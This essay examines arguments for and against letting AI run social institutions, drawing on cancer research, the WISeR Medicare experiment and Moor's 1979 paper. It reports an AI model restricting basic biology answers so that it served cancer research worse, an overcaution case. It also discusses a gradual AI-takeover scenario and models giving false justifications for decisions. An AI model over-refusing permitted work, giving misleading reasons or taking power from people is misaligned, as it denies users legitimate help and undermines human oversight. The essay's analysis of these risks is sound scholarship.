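# Limits on the automation of social institutions by AI

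## The argument from curing disease to running institutions

Automating social institutions means using computer systems to do some of the work of governing a society, such as judging cases, paying benefits, setting interest rates, and making and enforcing rules. Public bodies already use software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI), to screen benefit claims, pick tax returns for audit and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. How much further automation should go is a question for law, economics and political philosophy as much as for computer science, and philosophers were debating it by the 1970s.

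Medicine is oddly prominent in the dispute. Politicians and AI executives who want AI to spread quickly tend to cite its potential against cancer. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, gives several examples. US interior secretary Doug Burgum counts a cancer cure among the wonderful things AI may bring, and energy secretary Chris Wright thinks it could make most cancers manageable. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, talks of curing all disease. Such hopes easily lead to the much larger claim that if AI can cure cancer, there are no grounds for keeping it out of the finance ministry.

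People who reason from AI curing disease to AI running institutions usually make at least one of three arguments, and often more. This section defines a few terms and then discusses the arguments separately, because they rest on different premises.

### Delegation, advice and power

Delegation means giving a system the power to settle a matter, as when a benefits agency's software stops a payment without an official's approval. Advice leaves the decision to a person, as when the same software flags the claim and a caseworker decides. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities, because letting a system act directly removes a chance to review the action first. It adds that a system with no formal authority can still steer the person who has it, and that a human reviewer offers little protection without information,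 competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. A caseworker who must clear four hundred flagged claims a day, for example, has so little time for each that the software in effect makes the decision.

A social institution, such as a court or a central bank, is a lasting arrangement of rules and offices that decides matters for many people. Legitimacy is whatever justifies a decision-maker's power over people, apart from how good the decisions are. A brilliant lawyer who walks into a courtroom and starts sentencing people has no legitimacy, however fair the sentences. Some writers think legitimacy permanently rules out leaving certain decisions to machines. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that no government can legitimately delegate decisions that determine fundamental rights, coerce people, cannot be undone, or call for moral judgment in context, "regardless of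 technical capability".

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) asked whether computers might become "full-fledged decision makers" on important matters of human welfare, rather than just tools for calculation or consultation. He separated the ability to decide from the power to decide. A retired judge may be able to decide a case better than the judge on the bench, but only the judge on the bench can send anyone to prison. Ability belongs to the decider, while power is conferred by other people, who need a reason to confer it. Much of the argument from medicine depends on whether ability alone is a good enough reason.

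### By analogy: better than doctors, so better than officials

The simplest form of the argument runs by comparison:

1. AI systems decide some medical questions better than doctors do.
2. The decisions of officials resemble those of doctors in the respects that let AI do better.
3. So AI systems can decide, or soon will, some official questions better than officials do.
4. Whoever decides a kind of question better should have the power to decide it.
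5. So AI systems should have the power to decide those official questions.

Moor makes a claim close to the fourth premise. Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* quotes a passage from a reprint of his article in which he sets aside the complaint that computers have limitations and says that the issue is "how well computer decision making compares with human decision making". Human officials have limitations too, so it is fair to ask for this comparison. But Moor thought the research of his day had not established that computers would ever match people at most intellectual work, and he held that computers should not choose human values and goals.

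The best-known modern source for the first three premises is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that take weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He guesses that such a system could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and that reductions of 95% or more in cancer deaths and incidence "seem possible". The essay then turns to poverty, peace and government. Amodei asks the same questions about every field, namely how much extra intelligence would help and what else holds progress back: the speed of the physical world, missing data, complexity, human constraints such as law and habit, and the laws of physics.

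Amodei likens the campaigns that eradicated diseases to the economic growth that made many poor countries rich. He writes that the decisions behind both clearly show high returns to intelligence, so AI can probably make them better than people now do. Several East Asian economies grew at about 10% a year in the late twentieth century because human planners made a few key policy decisions, and he finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or beat that. His dream scenario for the developing world is growth of 20% a year, half of it from "AI-enabled economic decisions".

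Amodei seems to envision AI finance ministers and central bankers giving very strong advice on a few major policy instruments, with governments still answerable for using them. Earlier in the same section, he says that governments neither will nor should turn over their economic policy to an AI that could solve the problem of central planning, even if one existed. He also asks how governments might adopt the AI ministers "while respecting the principle of self-determination", which suggests a service they could decline. He is more explicit about courts, where he is not proposing to replace judges literally and pictures AI systems working alongside them as an aid. However, he never specifies who would authorize economic decisions, and the titles suggest delegation because ministers and central bankers make decisions. Someone who quotes only the line about finance ministers will therefore get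 a different impression of the essay.

So Amodei accepts the premises about ability but rejects the one about power. He trusts the ability premises less the further the subject is from biology. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health, and he calls his ideas about better government "somewhat vague" and possibly utopian.

He is right to stop before premise 4, and medicine shows why. A doctor may judge better than her patient, but she still needs his consent to operate, and he may refuse for a bad reason. Even if a diagnostic system outperforms every radiologist, the patient and the hospital decide whether to act on its findings. Medicine therefore provides plenty of evidence about ability but hardly any precedent for giving those with ability power over people who have not agreed. Whether premise 2 holds is a separate question.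 It requires a budget to be enough like a tumour that skill at one predicts skill at the other, and that depends on whether anyone can check the answer.

### By package: no cures without the rest

Someone can give up the analogy entirely and still reach the same place. On this view it makes no difference whether governing resembles medicine, because the cures and the automated institutions arrive together:

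1. Rapid cures for most diseases need AI systems that can do nearly everything human researchers do, and much of the manufacturing and delivery as well.
2. Systems that capable will also take over the work of officials, managers and judges, and nobody can have the one without the other.
3. The cures are worth that price.
4. So people should accept the automation of institutions.

Amodei holds a version of the first premise. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, rather than a tool for analysing data. A reply beneath *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an economic reason for the same view. Extra spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed complementary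 industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that research alone would not have created. Similarly, the reply argues, better medical AI will not be enough to cure cancer, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, will matter much less to health than general-purpose agents that can stand in for workers across many jobs. The reply adds that the agents' usefulness also makes them dangerous, and that the two are "intrinsically linked".

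If that is right, a system capable of doing medicine would also be capable of nearly everything else, but a state could still permit some uses and forbid others. States license surgeons to operate on people but forbid them to sentence defendants, although surgeons could surely learn to do it. Similarly, a state could license a general system to run a laboratory and forbid it to rule on asylum claims. On Moor's distinction, then, premise 2 fails as a claim about what must happen.

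The argument is harder to dismiss as a forecast. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, once described how this might happen. In his scenario, firms adopt AI because it is cheap, human labour loses its value, and people hand over "all the keys of power" while keeping the nominal titles. No law gives an AI formal office. The AI systems' values later drift away from human ones, and he said then that the result would be very bad.

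Barnett has since become the clearest defender of the package. In a 2025 online exchange about his company's case for full automation, he distinguished violent disempowerment, in which AI systems seize power by force, from voluntary disempowerment, in which people transfer power to them through legal and economic processes. He thinks violent disempowerment would be wrong, but that the voluntary kind is likely to be good, or at worst neutral. He would welcome a world in which AI systems gained legal rights and people hired them to run society. His main reason for speeding up AI is that it could bring medical breakthroughs that save billions of lives, and his secondary reason is general prosperity. He still regards the earlier sketch as his best guess at how AI could go wrong, but he considers a violent takeover unlikely and doubts that a pause would reduce the risk much.

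Another participant pressed him on a case in which AI systems break no law but large numbers of people lose the means to live. Barnett agreed that this would be bad whoever caused it, but said he expects enough abundance for dividends, welfare payments, charity, family support and the remaining human jobs to keep nearly everyone comfortable. That may be a fair answer about poverty, but it does not address whether the change is "voluntary". A firm's owners have agreed when it replaces its managers, but when a legislature hands a welfare system to software, the claimants have agreed only as voters, which is a weak form of agreement, and people born later have not agreed at all. How much this matters depends largely on whether they could take the power back.

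### By cost of delay: every limit has a death toll

The last form of the argument makes no claim about what AI would be like in office. It puts the burden on whoever wants a limit:

1. Very large numbers of people die each day of causes that better medicine could prevent.
2. Advanced AI would bring that medicine sooner.
3. Limits on automation slow AI down.
4. So each limit costs lives, in proportion to the delay, and only a larger saving of lives elsewhere could justify it.

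In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, Tristan Harris, a critic of the AI industry, describes the idea of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress would have saved. By that reasoning, he says, anyone who wants to slow AI down is "essentially letting people die".

The journalist Kelsey Piper made the most sympathetic case for the argument in her 2023 essay *The costs of caution*, though she did not accept its conclusion. She was answering a man who had asked supporters of a moratorium to think of terminally ill patients who could not wait, and she thought he deserved a serious reply. About 150,000 people die every day, she wrote, nearly all of them from causes that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent, and five million families a year lose a child under five. Research is short of people, with only tens of thousands of top biomedical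 researchers in the world, but AI that could do their work might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. Anyone who had expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should therefore expect a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

Then she turned round. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and hastening advanced AI might be their best shot at living much longer. She still wanted to go more slowly, because the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery seemed too high. Her complaint was with allies who asked why anyone would gamble the world for trivial toys, as though caution were free. (By 2026, Demsas reports, Piper had become sceptical about AI in cancer research in particular, on the ground that too many of the tasks involved have no checkable answer.)

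*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* conditionally accepts the conclusion that Piper refused. The writer would give up a year of progress to cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but would not give up a decade to cut it by one point. This usefully turns a moral dispute into a question that can be worked out, namely how much delay a given reduction in risk justifies.

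### The break-even risk

Suppose that delaying AI by one year delays a complete cure for cancer by exactly one year. The cost is a year's cancer deaths, D. Suppose too that the delay lowers by some amount *r* the probability of a permanent catastrophe that kills everyone alive, N people. The expected saving is *r* × N, and the delay breaks even when

*r* = D / N.

Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* puts cancer deaths at more than 188,000 a week, or about 9.8 million a year, which is about 0.12% of the world's eight billion people. A year's delay would therefore save at least as many lives as it cost, in expectation, if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 800. Piper's daily figure can be used to do the same calculation for deaths from every cause, on the generous assumption that AI would abolish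 death.

| Deaths counted | Length of delay | Deaths during the delay | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 year | 9.8 million | 0.12 points |
| All causes | 1 year | 55 million | 0.7 points |
| Cancer | 10 years | 98 million | 1.2 points |
| All causes | 10 years | 550 million | 6.8 points |

Both of the essay's conclusions hold when deaths from all causes are counted. Delaying one year to gain ten points gains about fifteen times what it loses, while delaying ten years to gain one point loses more than it gains. (The essay puts the toll of a lost decade at nearly a billion deaths, which looks too high against Piper's 550 million.) If only cancer deaths are counted, the second conclusion barely holds, because a ten-year delay loses 1.2 points to gain one, which is close to even. The case against a long delay therefore depends on curing ageing and heart disease as well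 as cancer, the cure usually mentioned.

The table cannot supply *r*. The essay's writer thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly change the odds, because aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia all became safe through use and repair, with little help from pauses. That is a reasonable account of those technologies, but their failures left plenty of people alive to learn from them, and the catastrophe in the formula by definition would not. The year's delay is justified if *r* is one in a hundred but not if it is one in ten thousand, and the number of cancer deaths does very little to show which estimate is right.

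The sum also treats all deaths alike, although people who die of cancer are older than average. If a cure gave each of them 15 more years, and the catastrophe took 40 from the average person (both numbers are only for illustration), the threshold would fall below 0.05 points. The sum ignores everyone not yet born as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose essay *Astronomical Waste* is the target of the Forum essay, estimated that a future in space could hold more than 10^23 human lives. With that number in place of N, the threshold drops to about one in ten thousand trillion, and almost any delay looks justified. The Forum essay objects that an AI which destroyed humanity would probably go on to build a great civilisation of its own. That objection works only for someone who values the replacement about as highly as the original. Even without Bostrom's estimate, adding just the people due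 to be born in the next hundred years, perhaps 13 billion at present rates, more than halves the threshold.

The formula leaves out self-government. A world in which everyone is alive and healthy scores as a complete success even if no voter, court or parliament can change a decision that matters. Barnett could largely accept that score, provided the transfer was peaceful. Someone who thinks people have a claim to rule themselves will object that the formula omits the issue in dispute, and better estimates of D or N would not fix that.

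When applied to institutions, the argument's most important gap is its assumption that the cures depend on delegating power to AI. The formula applies to a delay to AI as a whole, but a limit on delegation is usually much narrower. If *f* is the share of the medical gain that has to wait for the power in question, the threshold becomes *f* × 0.12 points. For a rule that only a human judge may pass sentence, or that a person must approve ending someone's disability benefit, *f* is about zero, because no drug trial depends on it. Such limits may have other drawbacks, such as slower or more erratic decisions, but they don't cause deaths by delaying cures.

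Drug regulators are a hard case because they do stand between a discovery and a patient. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the American and European agencies, and he fears that a flood of AI-designed drugs will overwhelm them. He wants the agencies to work out now what it would take to accept AI modelling of doses and toxicity in place of slower tests. This would change the evidence they accept, but they would still decide whether to approve a drug. He wants stricter rules for AI itself, with compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block those that present unacceptable risks in four areas (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three). Anyone who strictly measures delay in lives lost would have to measure delays caused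 by this power the same way, but Amodei still asks for it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes the 2024 essay as a picture of a world that had already dealt with the risks, so his 95% figure was not an argument for skipping such steps either.

Unlike most people who make these calculations, Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, is waiting for a cure. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she explains that she carries a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer by age 40 to one in four. Her mother, who has the same mutation, was diagnosed at 45. Surgeons have removed Pierson's ovaries, so she can no longer have children naturally. Amodei mentored her when she was a student hoping to use AI to detect cancer. She nevertheless finds herself hoping that the next models disappoint.

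Pierson would wait partly because she doubts a cure is near, and to that extent she loses less by waiting than it seems. Her other reason would hold even if a cure were near. She writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if a cure were its only result, but that its effects reach much further and institutions are not ready for them. Her example is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The company first restricted its answers on basic biology, which made it worse for cancer research than weaker models, and then withdrew it altogether after a government order barred foreign nationals from using it. Pierson in effect accepts the package argument's claim that the cures come bundled with everything else, and treats it as a reason to go slowly. She would rather wait, in a line that Transformer quotes, so that "we do not lose the things that make cancer worth curing". Another carrier might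 well choose differently, and a patient with six months to live has a much stronger reason to. Her essay does not establish the size of *r*, but it is evidence against the suggestion that only people with nothing to lose would ask for a delay.

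## What AI contributes against cancer

A premise of the package argument is that cures depend on systems able to do nearly everything, and a premise of the argument from delay is that cures depend on giving such systems power. Both can be compared with the work AI already does in medicine by asking, in each case, what the software decides, what people still decide, and what power over others the work requires.

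### Reading mammograms

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Normally, two radiologists examine every scan, a safeguard called double reading. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson tested whether software could safely replace some of that work (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard double reading (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The software sent some scans to one radiologist and others to two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

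Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and had a 44% lower reading workload, according to Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*. Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause trouble. The trial's researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

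Some headlines reported that as a 12% reduction, which overstates the result. The rates work out at about 82 women against 93, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not meaningfully worse than the old one, and it showed this for interval cancers.

The result on sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, is stronger. Sensitivity was 73.8% with standard reading, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and the trial's other figures imply about 80% with AI. A difference this large would seldom arise by chance. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the radiologists did not find the extra cancers by recalling more healthy women. However, detecting a harmless tumour raises sensitivity as much as detecting a dangerous one.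 None of these measures includes deaths, and data on deaths would take many more years to collect.

The software alone determines how many radiologists look at a scan. This is a narrow delegation, and the trial measured its consequences in more than 50,000 women. A radiologist still decides whether to recall a woman for further tests, and the woman decides whether to go. The hospital needs no new power over anyone to use the system, and it can return to double reading as long as enough radiologists keep up the skill.

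### Designing drugs

AlphaFold is the usual example of AI in basic biology. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body. Researchers had taken about 50 years to work out half of them by hand. *Transformer* explains why this problem suited AI so well. The Protein Data Bank already held a huge, clean set of known structures, the answer always took the same form, and biologists had tools for checking it. Cancer has no such data bank, and a treatment could be anything from a pill to a living cell therapy. Cancer is also more than 200 diseases, and a single faulty protein doesn't explain most of them.

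AI has helped produce drugs that reach patients in trials. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for twelve weeks. Those on the highest once-daily dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on the placebo lost about 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than twenty people, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety.

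Transformer reported in 2026 that no drug labelled as discovered by AI had reached the market. Moderna used machine learning to develop a cancer vaccine, which AI enthusiasts on social media were claiming at the time as an AI discovery. But the vaccine's first human trial began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the laboratory work had started years earlier.

In each case the software proposes a structure or a molecule. Researchers decide what to test, patients decide whether to enrol in trials, and a regulator decides whether anyone may sell the result. The developer needs a laboratory and a lot of money, but does not need any authority over the public.

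### Javorsky's case that intelligence is not what is missing

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, thinks AI companies have misidentified the problem. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, March 2026), she argues that medicine already has more intelligence than it can use. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year hardly rose. When her father fell ill in 2011 with the oesophageal cancer that killed him, her textbooks put the five-year survival rate at 20%. When she looked again 14 years later, it was 21.9%.

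She told the Center for Humane Technology that there are too many scientists for the laboratory benches. This seems to contradict Kelsey Piper's complaint that research is short of people. Both could be right if first-rate researchers are scarce and laboratory capacity is scarcer, but then adding millions of artificial researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for laboratory space.

Javorsky names four main obstacles:

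- **Data.** Hospitals designed electronic health records for billing, and up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate. A model trained on the published literature therefore learns its errors and its preference for positive results.
- **Complexity.** Biology has no complete set of rules like those of chess, so researchers have to measure what they cannot calculate. A widely used list of the basic features of cancer grew from six in 2000 to at least fourteen in 2022.
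- **Time.** By her figures 97% of cures in mice fail in people, so the decisive experiments have to be on people, at the speed of the disease.
- **Incentives.** Researchers validated halicin, an antibiotic that AI discovered, in 2020. It has not reached patients, which Javorsky puts down to money, since doctors must use new antibiotics sparingly and companies cannot earn much from them.

Efforts to fix the data problem give her some support. In a World Economic Forum article (2026), the organisers of a joint project between research centres and the company 10x Genomics describe how they are standardising data on immunotherapy, which turns the immune system against tumours. The first participants have agreed to contribute early findings, but the organisers acknowledge that companies have reasons to guard theirs. Most of the work is getting people to agree on formats and share their data.

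Parts of the essay overstate the case. The American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since its peak in 1991, but AI vs Cancer's *The Roadmap Forward*, the essay's companion plan, claims that cancer mortality has barely changed since the 1970s. This gives the opposing side little support, though, because a large part of the decline came from people giving up smoking. The doubling of medical knowledge is also a poor measure of intelligence, because it mostly reflects how much people publish. If many of those papers are unreliable, a better reader may be able to sort them out.

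### What stronger systems might change

Amodei's virtual biologist is the obvious reply to Javorsky, whose evidence concerns tools that only analyse data. A system that ran its own experiments could also work on the lack of data. Knowing which of a thousand experiments to run is a form of intelligence, and it would produce more useful results from each laboratory bench.

In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, agrees with much of Javorsky's essay and calls Amodei's predictions about lifespan deluded. But he thinks Javorsky underrates the need for better algorithms, because current AI systems learn mainly from human language and reason badly about chemistry and biology. If he is right, a particular kind of intelligence is one of the bottlenecks after all.

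The disagreement is sharpest over clinical trials. Asimov Press's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* says Amodei predicted that trials could take a single year, and objects that a better drug does not speed up recruitment, paperwork or the shipping of refrigerated vials. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, adds in *Transformer* that improving a drug's odds of working does not make it faster to prove that it works.

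She is right about the odds, but the size of the effect matters too. Suppose a trial divides patients equally between a new drug and the existing treatment, and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of missing a real benefit. The number of deaths *d* that researchers must observe before they can compare survival is roughly

*d* = 31.4 / (ln *h*)²

where *h* is the death rate on the new drug divided by the death rate on the old treatment. A drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth (*h* = 0.8) needs about 630 deaths. One that halves it needs about 65, so the trial can be much smaller or finish much sooner. If AI produced drugs that strong, Amodei's forecast of faster trials would be partly right even with no change to the rules.

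Two limits remain. Showing that remission lasts five years takes at least five years. Small trials also miss rare harms. If none of 300 patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be about one in 100. The usual hope is to find a biomarker, such as a substance in the blood, that predicts survival reliably enough to be measured instead. Amodei, Teslo and Javorsky all want better biomarkers. Javorsky calls validating them the most valuable technical problem in medicine, but says it will take at least one full cycle of the disease in people.

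Results so far favour Javorsky. AI has done best at reading mammograms and predicting protein shapes, where good data and a way to check the answer already existed. Amodei himself wrote in 2026 that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". The lack of an AI-designed drug on the market is weaker evidence than it looks, because at the approval times he cites, a molecule designed in 2023 could hardly be on sale yet.

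Present tools are also weak evidence of what a system that could run a laboratory might achieve. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with bench work, but that superintelligence combined with better hardware could make autonomous laboratories more realistic. Javorsky's account therefore seems reliable for the next few years but less certain after that.

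### If the bottleneck is an institution

If Javorsky is right, the package argument is much weaker, because specialised tools and better-run institutions could deliver many of the gains without a system that does everything. In her roadmap, she proposes funding existing AI tools, expanding proven screening and treatment, and then working through ten obstacles, from missing data to drug regulation.

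The same diagnosis can also support more automation. If regulators, insurers and record-keepers hold cures back, someone could reasonably propose automating them. Javorsky goes some way toward this. She lists AI for clinical trials and regulatory work among the tools to support, and hopes AI can cut administrative friction.

Javorsky's proposals for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggest where automation could stop. She notes that a drug that works very well in 30% of patients may fail a trial that measures only the average effect. She wants the agency to grant more conditional approvals, require follow-up trials and withdraw drugs quickly when those trials fail. Software could help identify the patients a drug would help and check a company's application. How much uncertainty patients should bear in exchange for earlier access is a different kind of question, and Javorsky says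 people differ in the risks they will accept. The agency would still make the decision, as it would under Amodei's proposals.

She also warns that AI speeds up whatever an institution already rewards. Her example is the AI scribe, software that writes up a doctor's notes. Hospitals presented scribes as a way to improve appointments, but the software also helped them bill for more expensive care. Automating health administration may therefore be riskier than automating laboratory work, because the people paying for the software and the people it affects often want different things.

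### Medicare's WISeR experiment

An American programme now offers a practical test. Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring doctors to seek permission first. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, introduced prior authorisation for more than a dozen procedures in six states under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It hired six technology companies to review requests with the help of AI. The procedures, which include spinal steroid injections, nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds, have nothing to do with curing cancer.

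CMS had reasons to try the programme. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, which rewards doctors for ordering more. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, which criticises the programme. The Federal Register notice (2025) cites evidence that earlier, limited uses of prior authorisation significantly reduced spending on the services concerned.

The companies apply the existing coverage rules, and CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* quotes this claim with some scepticism.

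More of the authority is delegated to the companies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to them. A doctor can treat the patient without submitting the request, but the same company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays and may refuse it after the treatment has been given.

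Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients* that Medicare pays its regular contractors the cost of their reviews. WISeR companies instead receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, and nothing when they approve a request. To calculate the payment for a refused request, CMS starts with the average regional spending on that item, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed.

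Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician, and the usual Medicare appeals are still available. The company that refused the request pays for handling resubmissions, can earn only one payment per patient for a given item, and loses that payment if the refusal is overturned. The National Law Review reports that CMS withholds payment for up to a year after a resubmission to see whether the refusal stands. CMS also audits decisions and can cut a company's pay or remove it from the programme.

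These rules make careless refusals less profitable, but they depend heavily on someone objecting. Let *P* be the payment for a refusal that stands, *q* the chance that a wrongful refusal is reversed, and *c* the expected cost to the company of further reviews and penalties. A wrongful refusal then earns, on average,

(1 − *q*) × *P* − *c*

while an approval earns zero. If most patients and doctors fight back, *q* is high and refusing wrongly loses money. If they give up, it can pay, unless an audit catches it. The sum does not show that any company refuses care on purpose. It does show that the safeguard is weakest for patients whose doctors have no time for paperwork.

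The early figures are hard to interpret. In Texas, the companies and officials estimated that about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. By those estimates, physicians approved about 58% of the requests that did not pass the first time. The software may have cautiously passed doubtful cases to people, as Cohere describes, or doctors may have initially received unwarranted refusals. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90% of requests, but Georgetown CHIR cautions that rates vary by service and that the Texas figures cover one state for a short period.

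The evidence of delay is clearer. Hanson describes letters that CMS sent between January and March, challenging four of the six companies. Genzeon in New Jersey was supposed to decide cases within three days, but 459 were awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer's portal in Ohio was still not working after an extended deadline. CMS also questioned the pattern of refusals by Virtix Health in Washington state. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes, while Zyter blamed a rushed start and said its clinical reviews were unaffected.

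Sixteen hospitals in Washington state reported in April that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Their reports come from a survey published by Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes WISeR. Doctors there gave Fu similar accounts in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. They said the programme had refused nerve stimulators to patients with severe incontinence.

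The number of patients who suffered lasting harm is unknown. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, finds "widespread delays and denials of care" and reports of harm in about 1,000 pages of records that her organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, obtained by suing CMS. Hanson is more cautious about the CMS letters, which do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

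Most of the documented failures are unsent letters, backlogs and a broken website, so they are little evidence of whether AI can judge a medical claim. But faster processing need not mean faster care. Most of these patients had previously needed no permission, so even a quick automated check could only add to their wait. WISeR is therefore poor evidence against using AI to shorten an existing queue at the FDA.

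WISeR's future depends on Congress. The GAO found that CMS should have submitted the programme to lawmakers before it took effect, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a bill to cut off the programme's funding, but the bill stalled, and a temporary spending law has kept the programme running until December 11. Instead of repealing the programme, lawmakers could let the software approve straightforward requests, leave refusals to public officials, and pay the companies for the cost of reviews, as Medicare already pays its other contractors.

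## Competence and goals

When a radiologist or a program misses a cancer on a mammogram, the cancer often turns up later, so researchers can count the misses. Counting a Medicare reviewer's mistakes is harder, because two good doctors may disagree about whether a patient needed an injection. Much of Moor's 1979 paper is about this difference. He asks what evidence would justify trusting a computer with a decision, and whether there are decisions a computer should not make even if it has earned that trust.

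### What a computer has to show

Moor argued that computers can make decisions. People who denied this could say that a tossed coin also selects a course of action, yet nobody thinks the coin decides. Moor's counterexample was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights as it played, sometimes against itself, until it beat a human champion. Because the program compared its options before picking one, Moor thought it decided in a much fuller sense than the coin. The program wasn't conscious, but he didn't think deciding required conscious thought, since drivers in heavy traffic make many decisions while thinking about something else.

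Moor thought that how well a computer makes decisions was a matter of evidence, and he wanted separate evidence for each kind of decision. DENDRAL, a program that inferred molecular structures from laboratory data, performed at an expert level on certain families of molecules and at a novice level or worse in most of the rest of chemistry. Its skill didn't carry over from one branch of chemistry to another, so nobody should assume that a computer good at reading scans will also be good at making budget decisions.

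The evidence needed to show competence depends on how clear the standard for judging decisions is. Under a clear standard, people can class each decision, or a series of them, as correct or incorrect. A bettor, for example, can show competence by consistently picking winning horses, without a theory of horses. Under a fuzzy standard, some decisions are hard to class this way. Moor's example is a professor's grades. Nobody can say how many of them were "correct", but a colleague can read the professor's reasons. A record of results is therefore the main evidence where standards are clear. Many decisions fall between clear and fuzzy standards, and justifications matter more as standards get fuzzier.

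Moor used MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, as an example of a computer working under fuzzy standards. A doctor entered a patient's laboratory results, and the program used more than 200 if-then rules to identify the likely bacteria and recommend a drug. It could also display its reasoning. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. The experts disagreed about some treatments, so that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have accepted each other's recommendations. Moor argued that a doctor could check the program's reasoning in the case at hand without waiting for a complete record of its performance.

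An AI system's justifications are weaker evidence now than they were in 1979. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had run. A large language model can write a persuasive case for almost any decision, including one it reached for other reasons, so an agency would have to test the reasons as well as read them. For instance, if the stated reason for refusing a claim is a missing scan, the agency can add a scan to the file and check whether the model then approves the claim.

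### Three rules that Moor rejected

Moor thought people might have good reasons to keep a decision for themselves even if a computer would make it competently. He considered three general rules for keeping decisions away from computers, but he called them "dubious maxims" and gave a counterexample to each.

Moor considered the rule that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. He saw its appeal, because a computer might competently choose which shoe someone should put on first and still make life worse. But if a computer were far better than people at certain medical decisions, and its diagnoses and suggested treatments saved many lives, he wrote, there would be "a powerful moral argument for letting computers decide", even if doctors wanted to make those decisions themselves.

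Another rule is that people should keep any task they do more competently than computers. Moor's counterexamples are tedious or dangerous jobs, such as some factory work and long space voyages, where sparing people the experience could be worth slightly worse decisions.

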